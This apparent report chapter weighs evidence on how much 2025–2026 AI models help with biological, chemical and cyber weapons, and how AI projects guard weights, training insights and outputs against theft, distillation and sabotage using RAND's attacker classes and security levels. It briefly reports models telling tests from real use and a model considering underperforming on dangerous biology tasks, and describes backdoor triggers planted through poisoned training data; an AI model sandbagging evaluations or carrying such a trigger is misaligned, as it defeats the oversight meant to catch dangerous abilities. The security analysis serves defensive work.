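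The participants' conversations with the models give some idea of why the benefit was small. The models gave usable instructions for one task but often got important details wrong for another. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but they asked for the correct ones about as often as people without it. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with AI lost some confidence in it, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

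If the pooled estimate is right, the models of mid-2025 did not turn untrained people into competent virologists, and they probably did not raise success on a typical task more than about 2.6-fold. Later models could help more, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. Their participants had only four hours of training in how to use AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. A determined group would practise more, but it would also have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory and combine the separate tasks into one project, which the trial did not test.

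We cannot predict how a new trial would turn out from better exam scores. Mid-2025 models already beat experts on written biology tests, but the novices who used them still struggled.

### What developers report about the models of 2026

Most of the evidence on newer models comes from the companies that make them. Anthropic publishes its findings in system cards, long documents released with its models, and uses two thresholds for chemical and biological (CB) weapons. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a known type of weapon with catastrophic potential. It has CB-2 capabilities if it can replace the experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing new weapons of this kind. Anthropic commits to stronger protection when a model reaches a threshold.

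The CB-1 label is partly a precaution. Anthropic says it is difficult to be fully confident whether a model has crossed that threshold, and it applies the label by default unless there is compelling evidence against it. Anthropic considered the help that Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model released in June, gives to people who otherwise lack the ability to make such weapons to be limited, with some uncertainty. In July, it treated Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) gives the same classification to Opus 5.5, released in September, and to Haiku 5.5, a small, fast model released in October. Its tests of Haiku 5.5 for this classification were all automated.

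OpenAI's closest equivalent to CB-1 is the "High" level for biology and chemistry in its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to grade dangerous abilities. OpenAI first applied that level in July 2025, to ChatGPT agent, also as a precaution. It had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

Anthropic's most detailed public evidence is in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and concerns Mythos 5 and its successor, Mythos 5.1. Each Mythos model has the same weights as the Fable model of the same number, but Fable is for the general public and has extra filters for biology and hacking, while Mythos is for vetted users. A thief who copied the weights of Fable 5 would therefore have Mythos 5. In most of the exercises with human participants, the testers used an earlier version without refusal training, which is roughly what a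 competent thief could make from a stolen copy.

| Trial | Participants | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, laboratory tasks | 153 novices | AI and internet against internet alone | 5.2% against 6.6% completed the core sequence |
| Anthropic, June, chemical plans | 10 chemists with doctorates | 7 with Mythos 5, 3 with internet alone | Moderate uplift; problems of scale unsolved |
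| Anthropic, June, biological plans | 5 teams of three | None without AI | Moderate to high uplift by the teams' own account; critical gaps in every plan |
| Anthropic, June, protecting a crop | 6 biologists, each paired with an AI expert | Specialists against generalists, all with AI | 2 of 3 generalist teams beat all 3 specialist teams |
| Anthropic, September, protecting a crop | 5 biologists, each paired with an AI expert | Specialists against generalists, all with AI | Specialist teams slightly ahead |

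Anthropic calls the crop exercise its strongest single piece of evidence for CB-2 capabilities. The teams had 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical engineered plant disease. This task was a harmless substitute for weapons work and required similar expertise. The graders estimated that each plan would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Two of the three teams whose biologists had no background in plant disease beat all three specialist teams, which suggests that the model could stand in for specialist knowledge.

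But six teams is a small sample. Even if specialist knowledge made no difference, two generalist teams would take the top two places one time in five. In September, two specialist teams did slightly better than three generalist teams. The graders could not reliably tell the specialists' work from the generalists', and Anthropic concludes that the model largely closes the gap between the two groups.

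That conclusion requires a comparison with teams working without the model, which neither exercise included, so we don't know how far apart specialists and generalists would have been on this task unaided. Seven of the nine participants who gave an opinion in September said they could not have completed the task without the model. Their opinion is relevant, but they were not asked to attempt the task unaided.

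The expert ratings are more modest. In September, Anthropic asked red-teamers to score the uplift from 0 to 4, where 2 means the model saves an expert meaningful time and 4 means it matches a world-leading expert. The biologists' median score was 2. Two chemists rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. Biologists who had tested both models rated Mythos 5.1 no higher than Mythos 5.

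Both system cards describe a model that is more useful to people who already know the subject well. It produced overoptimistic plans and revised them when a reviewer objected. According to the September card, users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its errors, while other users built on them. This fits the laboratory trial, where novices had nobody to tell them when an answer was wrong.

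Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, mainly because the model rarely produced new ideas and its strategic judgement was poor. But it called the decision much less clear than for earlier models. It thought that Mythos 5 could probably speed up a well-resourced expert team working on a new biological weapon and materially improve the team's chances of success.

A model can be below CB-2 and still be valuable to a state that steals it, because neither CB-1 nor CB-2 directly measures how much the model speeds up a team of experts. CB-1 concerns people with only basic training, and CB-2 concerns whether the model can replace a scarce expert. Speeding up experts is the help an intelligence service could use most easily. In the same system card, Anthropic says a determined and well-resourced state could have "a significant chance" of gaining access to the model's biological abilities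 without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. It did not think such states were making this a priority.

MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent review of the public evidence, points out that the CB-2 judgement depends heavily on exercises with small groups of people. MCNAIR knew of no automated test for CB-2 that Anthropic had introduced since May 2026. Anthropic also plans to drop one of its older automated tests, on genetic design, because a pass may be weak evidence that the design would work.

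Tests may miss some abilities. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which could hide dangerous abilities from the developer. The version of Mythos 5 without refusal training sometimes considered refusing or underperforming on dangerous biology tasks. Anthropic saw this on only a small fraction of tasks and thinks it did not change the overall result.

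### Materials, equipment and skill

Advice helps most where lack of knowledge is the main obstacle, and weapons of mass destruction differ widely in this respect.

Producing the enriched uranium or plutonium for a nuclear weapon takes large plants, many staff and several years, and foreign governments watch for such plants. A model might save a state with an existing programme some engineering time, but it would do little for a small group with no material. Public evidence on how much models help with nuclear weapons is scarce, partly because governments keep much of the relevant knowledge secret. A radiological weapon is technically simpler, but the builder still has to obtain the radioactive material.

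An AI model can receive a high uplift rating for chemical weapons even if the harm it makes possible is limited. In June, Anthropic's chemistry experts rated the uplift from Mythos 5 higher than the biologists did, at or near the level of a specialist in a few areas. But the plans ran into problems with large-scale production that the model could not solve, and they would still have needed trained chemists to carry them out. Because a chemical does not multiply after its release, killing very large numbers of people takes large quantities, with the equipment, space and purchases that this requires.

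A contagious disease can spread far beyond the first people infected, so a biological weapon does not need production on that scale. Skill and judgement are a larger part of the obstacle, and a model might be able to supply some of both, so the results of the laboratory trial are important. They suggest that in 2025 hands-on work was still a serious barrier for novices, even when they were given a laboratory and materials. The results don't apply to a team that already has those skills.

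### Why the evidence on hacking is stronger

A model can carry out a cyberattack itself, so testers can measure the whole task instead of asking experts to judge a plan. AISI does this with its simulated networks, and in July OpenAI's models succeeded against a real company, Hugging Face. In September GPT-6 Astra became the first OpenAI model that the company rated "Critical" for cyber abilities, the highest level in its framework. Anthropic describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as its strongest released models for hacking.

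These results are a poor guide to biology or chemistry, where a failed experiment may take days and leave no clear explanation. Software runs in seconds and often reports why it failed, so a model can try again immediately and at little expense.

### From current models to superhuman ones

Aschenbrenner's case for security was about systems far more capable than these, able to invent new weapons of mass destruction. Those systems don't exist yet and can't be tested, so this part of premise 1 is an extrapolation, though some of it is better supported than the rest.

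There is already some evidence that AI is superhuman at some narrow tasks. Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, gave 57 skilled people a two-to-three-hour task in which they designed biological sequences and predicted their properties. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5, on average, did better than three quarters of them on design and nine tenths on prediction. In one of its eight attempts, its best design beat every participant's best design. But the task was short, took place on a computer and had a clear score.

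A generally superhuman system would remove more obstacles. It would not have the weak ideas and poor judgement that kept Mythos 5 below CB-2, because the best human experts do not have those weaknesses. It might also be a much better teacher, able to notice and correct a beginner's misunderstanding before it ruined an experiment. Hong and colleagues mention that augmented reality and laboratory automation could make AI more useful to novices. Either could reduce the need for hands-on skill, though the group would also have to obtain the automation equipment.

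A more intelligent AI cannot supply missing uranium or make cells grow as fast as the user likes. Anthropic says it could not test the biological designs that Mythos 5 produced, so it does not know whether they would work. A superhuman system could make better predictions, but a group would still need some experiments to check them.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a project takes 24 months, with 12 spent on thinking and planning and 12 on physical work. A system that made all the thinking instantaneous would only halve the total, to 12 months. If its designs also halved the number of experiments needed, the project would take about 6 months. To shorten it to a few weeks, the system would have to predict the behaviour of living things so well that the group needed hardly any experiments. We don't yet know whether that is possible in a field as complicated as biology.

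A much more intelligent system might find routes that people have missed, and people have often been wrong about what a new technology could do, so security planning should take the possibility into account. Someone with Yudkowsky's expectations would go further and object that a list of obstacles reflects the limits of human imagination, and that such a system would find those routes. But this objection applies equally to every obstacle anyone could name, so it doesn't help in judging how likely or how fast such a breakthrough would be.

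Recent results do not show a clear trend to extrapolate either. On the older version of the Virology Capabilities Test, Mythos Preview scored 57% and Mythos 5 scored 56%. On a revised version, Anthropic reports scores of 59% for Mythos 5 and 58% for Mythos 5.1. Yet an outside panel of red-teamers found Mythos 5 more capable overall than Mythos Preview, so the test may no longer distinguish between the best models.

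Repeating the novice trial with each new generation of models would replace some of this extrapolation with measurement, and adding a third group with an open-weight model would show what a thief gains over someone who downloads one. But to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 5% to 7%, the same 2 points as in the invented example, a trial would need roughly 2,200 participants in each group, compared with about 76 in the trial by Hong and colleagues.

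## What a project has to protect

An AI project that could give this kind of help has assets that an intruder might want to steal or change. Security specialists protect three properties of these assets. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read them, and a project loses it when an intruder copies the weights. Integrity means that only authorised people can change them, so an intruder who slips harmful examples into the training data violates it. Availability means that authorised people can use them when needed, which an attacker can prevent by wiping the servers during a training run.

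For weapons risks, availability usually matters less than the other two properties, but the safeguards must be available whenever the model is. If the filters crash and the model keeps answering, dangerous requests get through. A developer can prevent this by making the model stop whenever its filters fail, though customers then lose the service.

Availability can also conflict with confidentiality. Spare copies of the weights let a developer recover from a fire or a wiped disk, but each copy is another file to guard. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), lists less secure copies among the ways attackers reach sensitive data. It describes five levels of protection, and the rules at the highest level allow no exceptions, even when systems are down.

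### Model weights

A thief can use stolen weights sooner than anything else a project owns, because running them takes computers but no research. The size of the weights helps the defender, because large files take time to copy. If a model has a trillion weights of one byte each, an intruder who sends them out at one megabit per second to avoid attracting attention needs about three months. The defender can also keep the weights in only a few places. RAND's 2024 framework for protecting weights requires that they stay on servers and never on laptops, starting from the second of its five levels. That rule prevents many of the attacks that begin with a stolen or infected computer.

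A computer has to read a model's weights to produce every answer, so a developer can't simply lock them away. RAND's framework distinguishes five settings in which a project uses the weights: training, research, internal use, the public API and installations on a customer's premises. Different staff and software have access in each setting, and an intruder only has to break into the least secure one. The weights can also reveal some of the techniques used to build the model, so a thief who takes them gets part of the research too.

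### Algorithmic insights

Algorithmic insights are roughly what Aschenbrenner called "algorithmic secrets". Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term for any new technique or design know-how that materially improves an AI system, from the idea to the code that implements it. They exclude raw data, model weights and anything already public.

Some insights concern the main training run, such as a better network design or a new way of cleaning data. Others, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), cheaply improve a finished base model. RLHF uses people's judgements of a model's answers to train it to give better ones. Still others help a trained model run faster or use its abilities better, for example by connecting it to tools.

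These insights save a great deal of computing. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer whose insights are two years ahead of a rival's needs an eighth as much computing for the same result. That figure probably overstates what a thief would gain from a single company, because the trend includes many techniques that researchers published.

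Insights that are quick to explain are hard to guard. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, is simple enough that it could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. A trick that takes two sentences to explain may be worth more than a training system with tens of thousands of lines of code, even though the trick is easier to steal.

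The same insight may exist in several forms. A training recipe may be in the code, an internal document, a slide for managers and the memories of everyone who worked on it. Even if a project encrypts the code, an engineer who changes jobs can take the recipe along. Outsiders can also infer some insights from the finished product, for example from how quickly it answers, and physical security does not prevent this.

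The RAND team catalogued 44 methods of attack. Most also threaten weights, but six are specific to insights, including drawing information out of staff in conversation, reading a screen over someone's shoulder and approaching former employees. The experts the team consulted worried most about attacks through people. They thought even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees, because these attacks depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. A company's own AI tools can also cause leaks, for example when a coding assistant with access to everything answers a question from someone who should not see the material.

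RAND matches each level of protection for insights to a class of attacker. Each level adds to the one below and to the corresponding protections for weights.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the added measures | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Intrusion detection; private copies of AI tools for internal tests | Very small |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Sensitive research stays within the teams that need it; encrypted devices; exit procedures for departing staff | Small |
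| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Formal compartments, each with a list of authorised people; no personal devices for AI research; monitoring for unusual behaviour | Noticeable |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Networks with no outside connection; two people needed to open the most sensitive material; shielded rooms; travel rules | Changes how the organisation operates |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Nobody works across the top compartments; cleared staff; no remote work; living quarters on site | Security comes before convenience and working systems |

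A project can choose different security levels for different assets, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights. Strictly protecting insights disrupts work more than protecting weights equally strictly, because the company has to restrict what hundreds of people say, write and take home, rather than just access to a file.

RAND based the levels on the judgement of 20 experts, whom it consulted at and after a workshop in May 2025. The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2. Those from intelligence mostly considered shielded and soundproofed rooms essential against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that they were worth the money. Nobody tested the levels by attacking a company that had adopted them, so the table shows what the experts think would be enough.

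### Which loss is worse

Stolen model weights are far more useful to a terrorist group than stolen insights about training. The group wants advice now, and one copy of a model is fairly cheap to run. Training insights are of little use to people who lack the chips, data and engineers to train a model.

Insights that take few resources to use are an exception. A small team might use a leaked method for retraining a model, or for connecting it to tools, to get more out of an open-weight model it had downloaded legally. The team would then get some of the benefit of a stolen model without needing the stolen weights.

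A state with its own AI industry might gain more from insights than from weights. The weights give it one model, which will be out of date within a year or so, while a better training method improves every model it builds afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use RLHF as an example. A developer that had stolen the method before its inventors published it would have had no new model to use, but it could have made all its later language models much more helpful. A small state with few chips is more like the terrorist group and would probably want the weights. A large state that needed a particular ability during a crisis might want them too.

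Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that protecting insights was more urgent than protecting weights, partly because stealing GPT-4 would help a rival so little. That reason is weaker in late 2026, when Anthropic treats even the small Haiku 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities. Theft of weights is now the more direct danger. Stolen insights take longer to do harm, but they can eventually help the same terrorist group. If the thief is a developer that publishes its weights, the insights improve a model that anyone can download, which shortens the open-weight lag.

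### Outputs that train a competitor

Even if the weights and insights stay secret, competitors can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means training their own model on its answers. Answers that include the model's reasoning are especially useful because the competitor's model can learn the steps as well as the conclusion.

American developers complained about distillation before the government did. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports that in early 2025 OpenAI, with Microsoft, was banning accounts it suspected of distillation. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of it in 2026. That September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accused six Chinese firms. The National Security Agency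 (NSA) handles American electronic espionage and protects secret government networks, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps defend civilian ones.

The agencies say the six firms have extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. According to Engadget, they also say that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable to train Kimi K3. Leading models are pre-trained on trillions of tokens, but post-training needs far fewer examples, and well-chosen ones can improve a model a great deal.

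China rejects the accusations and has promised "countermeasures" if America uses them as a pretext to hold back China's AI industry, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. The American companies have a commercial interest in the dispute, since cheap open models undercut their prices. Distillation is also not limited to China. Engadget notes that Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that his company xAI had trained models on OpenAI's outputs. His admission is some evidence that competitors find distillation worthwhile, but it doesn't show the scale of the Chinese campaigns.

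DeepSeek shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell what a competitor has taken. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite its V3 and R1 models as examples of what good algorithms can do, because the models rivalled leading American ones with about a tenth of the computing and budget. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for V3's final training run, excluding earlier research. The three agencies object that this figure also excludes the true cost of data from distillation, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). If they are right, some of the apparent efficiency came from other companies' work.

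Developers can look for accounts that are active day and night without breaks, new subscriptions that reach their usage limit almost immediately, and groups of accounts that behave alike. In response, distillers spread their requests over many accounts and providers. They also use "transfer stations", grey-market services that pass on requests and hide where they come from. When a developer blocks one route, software moves the traffic to another.

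The agencies also suggest giving suspected distillers less detailed reasoning or moving them to a weaker model without telling them. This would make the stolen data less useful, but an honest company whose software runs all night could be mistaken for a distiller and get worse answers without knowing why. Anthropic has its models summarise their reasoning before they answer, which affects every customer but doesn't require guessing which ones are distillers.

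None of these measures stops the trade in chat logs. Tom's Hardware reports that foreign developers buy records of conversations from third-party services that use American models. The conversations come from ordinary users, so nothing about their accounts looks suspicious, and by the time the American developer hears of a sale, the buyer already has the data.

Distillation is a less direct weapons risk than theft. Distillers can train only on what the public model writes, so filters that block dangerous biology also keep it out of their training data. Help Net Security lists reasoning, coding, mathematics and customer service among the targeted abilities, none of which is specific to weapons. But a model that reasons better in general may also reason better about biology.

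### Outputs that are dangerous in themselves

Some of a model's answers are dangerous even in the hands of someone who has no access to the model. If a system produced the design of a new weapon, or an attack on widely used software, a thief would need only the document. A case in late 2026 suggested how companies and governments might handle such a result. It concerned cryptography, the mathematics that scrambles information so that only someone with the key can read it.

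On 30 November, after two weeks of rumours that an AI had secretly broken standard encryption, Anthropic published four papers on results from an internal version of Claude. One paper describes a new way for a quantum computer to attack two recent encryption standards, according to Martin's *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026). The standards are meant to withstand quantum computers, which can solve certain problems much faster than ordinary machines. The attack would take more operations than there are atoms in the universe, and nobody has yet built a quantum computer large enough to run it. The other three papers support the security of this kind of encryption.

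Two days later, the US government's NSA, CISA and Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president, said in a joint statement that AI companies had also disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". They said these did "not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). The same day, the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption immediately. It called the discoveries, together with possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat" (CBS News, *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*).

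Sabin (2026) points out in *NSA urges immediate shift to safer, new encryption* that the NSA named neither the companies nor the algorithms. For a day it was unclear whether the warning was just about Anthropic's papers. Then Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was new, valid and separate from Anthropic's work. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Whitehouse saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to use the discovery. He would not say whether an attack needs a quantum computer.

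The two American descriptions are compatible, because an attack can be a significant threat without being immediate or widespread. Spies can record encrypted messages today and read them when an attack becomes practical. Suppose that a government needs to keep a message secret for 20 years, that replacing its equipment takes five years, and that the attack becomes practical in 15. A message that it sends just before the replacement has to stay secret until year 25, but a spy can read it from year 15. The government should therefore start replacing its equipment now. Most people's messages don't need to stay secret for nearly as long, so the same discovery is less urgent for them.

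Outsiders can't check any of this while the details stay secret. But the agencies' statements are enough to show that an AI company can hold a result that intelligence services take seriously, and that the result itself needs guarding. CBS News says that thieves might steal any code-breaking methods the companies find. Such a method could fit into a few pages and might be in a chat history, a researcher's notes or an email to a colleague, so protecting the weights alone would not protect it. The British agency heard of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and an AI company would need similar channels to report a result without leaking it.

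Even if a project keeps the details of a discovery secret, other researchers know that a valid discovery exists. That makes looking for it more attractive, as in Bostrom's hypothetical ban on nuclear physics.

Cryptography is also a favourable case, because governments had already approved replacement standards. Even so, Britain is giving its highest-priority systems until the end of 2030 to adopt them. If an AI system designed a new pathogen, there might be no vaccine ready to distribute, and the project might have to keep the design secret for much longer.

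### Sabotage

Sabotage is a failure of integrity, unlike the losses discussed so far, which are all failures of confidentiality. An intruder can sabotage a model at several stages of its development.

A project has to protect its training data, which is difficult to screen because developers collect more text than anyone could read, some of it from sources outsiders can edit. If an attacker uses the data to plant a trigger phrase, the finished model behaves normally until somebody uses the phrase. An intruder with access to the weights could plant the same trigger by training the model a little further.

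Ordinary tests are unlikely to find a hidden trigger. If the trigger is a sequence of five words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10²⁰ possibilities, and trying them all at a billion per second would take more than 3,000 years. Testers can improve on random guessing, for example by examining the training data or the model's internal workings, but failing to find a trigger doesn't prove that there is none.

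Attackers can also tamper with the software and hardware that the model runs on. AI developers use freely available software from many contributors, and RAND's experts thought that attackers of every class could exploit this, for example by corrupting a component that a project installs. They considered hardware much harder for amateurs to tamper with, since it takes physical access, contacts in manufacturing or a long-term presence. A state might be able to do it. An altered chip could copy the weights, falsify the activity records or change the results of calculations, and software running on it might not detect the change.

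Experts take sabotage seriously, though there is less public evidence about it than about theft. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks what the field should work on, with help from more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and civil society. Its top priority is a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging critical AI assets. Several of its authors work for companies that sell AI security, a conflict of interest they disclose. The ranking reflects what well-placed people worry about, but does not measure how often anyone sabotages a model.

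A sabotaged model could be worse than a stolen one because its owner keeps trusting it. A theft leaves the developer with a model that works as intended, but after successful sabotage, the developer, its customers and perhaps its government all use a model that somebody else partly controls. If a DNA synthesis company used such a model to screen its customers, the saboteur could make it approve a particular order. The saboteur wouldn't need computers to run the model, because the developer would pay to run it.

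Sabotage can also lead to theft or spread to later models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an attacker could poison the training data so that a model gathers a company's insights and sends them out when triggered. If developers use a sabotaged model to write code or training examples for its successor, the successor may inherit the fault.

Theft is worse than sabotage in one respect, because nobody can recall a stolen copy, while a developer that discovers sabotage can withdraw the model and return to an earlier version. To do that, it needs a copy that the intruder could not alter and a reliable record of when the intrusion began. It must also check every later model that learned from the sabotaged one.

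## Attackers and security levels

How well a project has to guard its model weights depends on who is trying to steal them. Measures that stop an amateur won't stop an intelligence service, and the stronger ones that might would slow down everyone's work. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) provides a common scale for discussing how much security is needed against different attackers.

### Five classes of attacker

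RAND defines five classes of attacker, which it calls operational capacities (OC1 to OC5), by the people, time and money that go into a single operation.

| Class | Staff | Time | Budget | What the attackers already have | Who runs such operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise | Days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking tools | Individual professional hackers |
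| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider | Months | Up to $1 million; much less for an insider | Major hacking infrastructure, or an insider's access | Crime syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, power to intercept communications | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups |
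| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Access that a state has built up over decades | The most capable states, for their highest priorities |

The classes describe operations rather than organisations. A skilled group that sends the same malicious email to thousands of companies is running an OC2 operation, even if it could do much more against a target it cared about. So whether a company could withstand an attack by China, for example, depends on how badly China wants what the company has. RAND estimates that the most capable countries can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful of OC5 ones.

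The budgets understate what states can do, because they cover only the operation itself. A state that has already found flaws in common software and tapped telephone cables can use those flaws and taps again at little extra cost. A company with $10 million could not buy the same capability.

Even so, theft can be cheap compared with training a model. Sella Nevo, the RAND study's lead author, says in 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* that a thief avoids at least hundreds of millions of dollars in costs. An OC4 operation would cost a few per cent of that. An OC5 operation could cost more than training the model, so it makes sense mainly for a state that lacks the chips or engineers, is short of time, or expects lasting access to every later model too.

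Insiders are hard to place in this scheme. A disgruntled researcher may have no budget and little hacking skill, but already has access that outsiders would need months to gain. RAND puts insiders in the same class as crime syndicates because defending against either costs about the same, though the defenses only partly overlap.

### Routes to the weights

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights, ranging from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building. It groups them into nine categories. Four cover ordinary hacking, in which attackers run their own code on the company's machines, take over staff accounts, break the system that controls access, or find a way around it. The other five are attacks specific to AI, eavesdropping and access to isolated networks, physical entry, tampering with suppliers, and human intelligence such as bribery.

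RAND listed most of the attack vectors because it found evidence that someone had used them successfully. It also included a few that most experts considered new but likely, and some that several experts said states had used in secret.

RAND interviewed 32 experts to estimate what each class of attacker could do. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, and the rest included government security specialists, people from the security industry and experts on insider threats. They scored the attack vectors from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker. Each score represents the chance that one operation by that class of attacker would succeed with that vector against an average technology company with only basic security.

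According to RAND's press release (2024), for example, an amateur has less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a model's machine-learning software (a score of 1 on the scale), while the most capable state has more than an 80% chance (a score of 5). The scores below are selected from RAND's full table.

| Route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving staff into giving access | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
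| Using known flaws in software that the company has not updated | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding flaws in the machine-learning software | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Bribing staff or winning their cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting an agent hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Reaching a network with no outside connection | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Distilling the model | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Having to complete several steps lowers a thief's chance of success. If a theft takes three steps and the thief has an 80% chance at each, the chance of completing all three is 0.8³, or about 51%, assuming the steps are independent. But a well-known company faces many attackers. If 20 amateurs each have a 5% chance at some step, the chance that at least one succeeds at it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A low score is therefore less reassuring for a famous company than for an obscure one.

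The scores are rough averages of opinion, and most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. The experts agreed much more about the three weaker classes than about states. RAND suspects the scores are too low, because many national-security experts told it that the vast majority of the top-level state operations they knew about had never become public.

The experts were also very unsure about attacks specific to AI, and their score for distillation shows why some caution was justified. In 2024 they gave even leading intelligence agencies only a 2. Two years later, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on a large scale. Distillation therefore mattered despite its low score, though the accusation doesn't quite contradict that score, because RAND asked about theft or mimicry of a model's weights and the companies allegedly copied only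 some abilities.

### Five levels of protection

Each security level, SL1 to SL5, is the protection a system needs against the attacker class with the same number, OC1 to OC5. RAND first placed each measure at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 for the route the measure blocks. Bribery scores 4 for OC3 and 1 for the weaker classes, so by this rule defences against it begin at SL3. Defences against a planted employee begin at SL4. RAND then adjusted the lists with the experts, partly because some measures work only in combination.

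| Level | What the system should withstand | How sure RAND is | General character |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts (OC1) | "Can likely thwart" them | Standard commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional opportunistic attacks (OC2) | "Can likely thwart" most | Good industry practice throughout the company, but no defence against insiders |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | "Can likely thwart" them | Few people and little software can reach the weights |
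| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers (OC4) | "Can likely thwart" most | Hardware enforces the most important limits, and work becomes less convenient |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | "Could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most | Extreme isolation, with some technology that did not exist in 2024 |

RAND is less confident at the top of the scale. A system that meets SL4 should stop most OC4 operations but will probably fail against some. The most capable countries can run more than 100 of these operations a year, so a determined state could try again after a failed attempt.

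RAND's lists of measures are its estimate of the minimum for each level, and completing a list doesn't certify that a system has reached that level. RAND calls the lists "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and says that judging whether a real system meets a level is difficult and even controversial. A company could have every item on the SL3 list and still have its weights stolen through a forgotten backup, since strong security in one place doesn't compensate for a gap in another.

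The levels also don't determine how much protection a particular model needs. RAND leaves that decision to others, because it depends on what the model can do and whether people can get the same help elsewhere. The levels cover only theft of the weights, so a high level doesn't show that the company is safe from sabotage. RAND also mostly assumes that the thief is a foreign state working in secret. Security is much harder for a company whose own government is willing to use force against it.

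### Which attackers matter for weapons

Any of the five classes of attacker might want to steal a frontier model, but their reasons differ, and so does the risk that someone will use the stolen copy to help make a weapon.

The groups most willing to use a weapon of mass destruction are mostly in OC3 or below. RAND includes well-resourced terrorist groups in OC3. A rich group that lacks hacking skills might hire OC3 criminals. Criminals might also steal a model for ransom and publish the weights if the company refused to pay, and an employee might publish them without demanding anything. In each case the copy could spread widely. SL3 is intended to prevent these thefts and leaks.

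Some states in OC4 have skilled hackers but a weak AI industry and few scientists to spare. RAND cites an allegation that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations, which is 40 to 80 times the largest OC4 budget. North Korea already has nuclear weapons, but a model that reduced its need for scarce experts could still help it make biological or chemical ones.

The states capable of OC5 operations have the least need for advice on making weapons of mass destruction and would want a frontier model mainly for its economic and military value.

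SL3 may not be enough, even if it stops the people who would use the weapon, because states that can get past it could lose what they steal despite trying to guard it. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools developed by the NSA, one of the world's most capable intelligence agencies. About a month later, malicious software called WannaCry used one of them to spread and infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries, according to figures RAND cites. The United States blamed North Korea for the attack, which would mean that the NSA had unintentionally supplied a weapon to a hostile state.

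A frontier model is a much larger file than a hacking tool, so it is harder to leak by accident. But a state has to let people use a stolen model to benefit from it. If its army, laboratories and several favoured companies all receive copies, the model is only as secure as the least careful of them keeps it.

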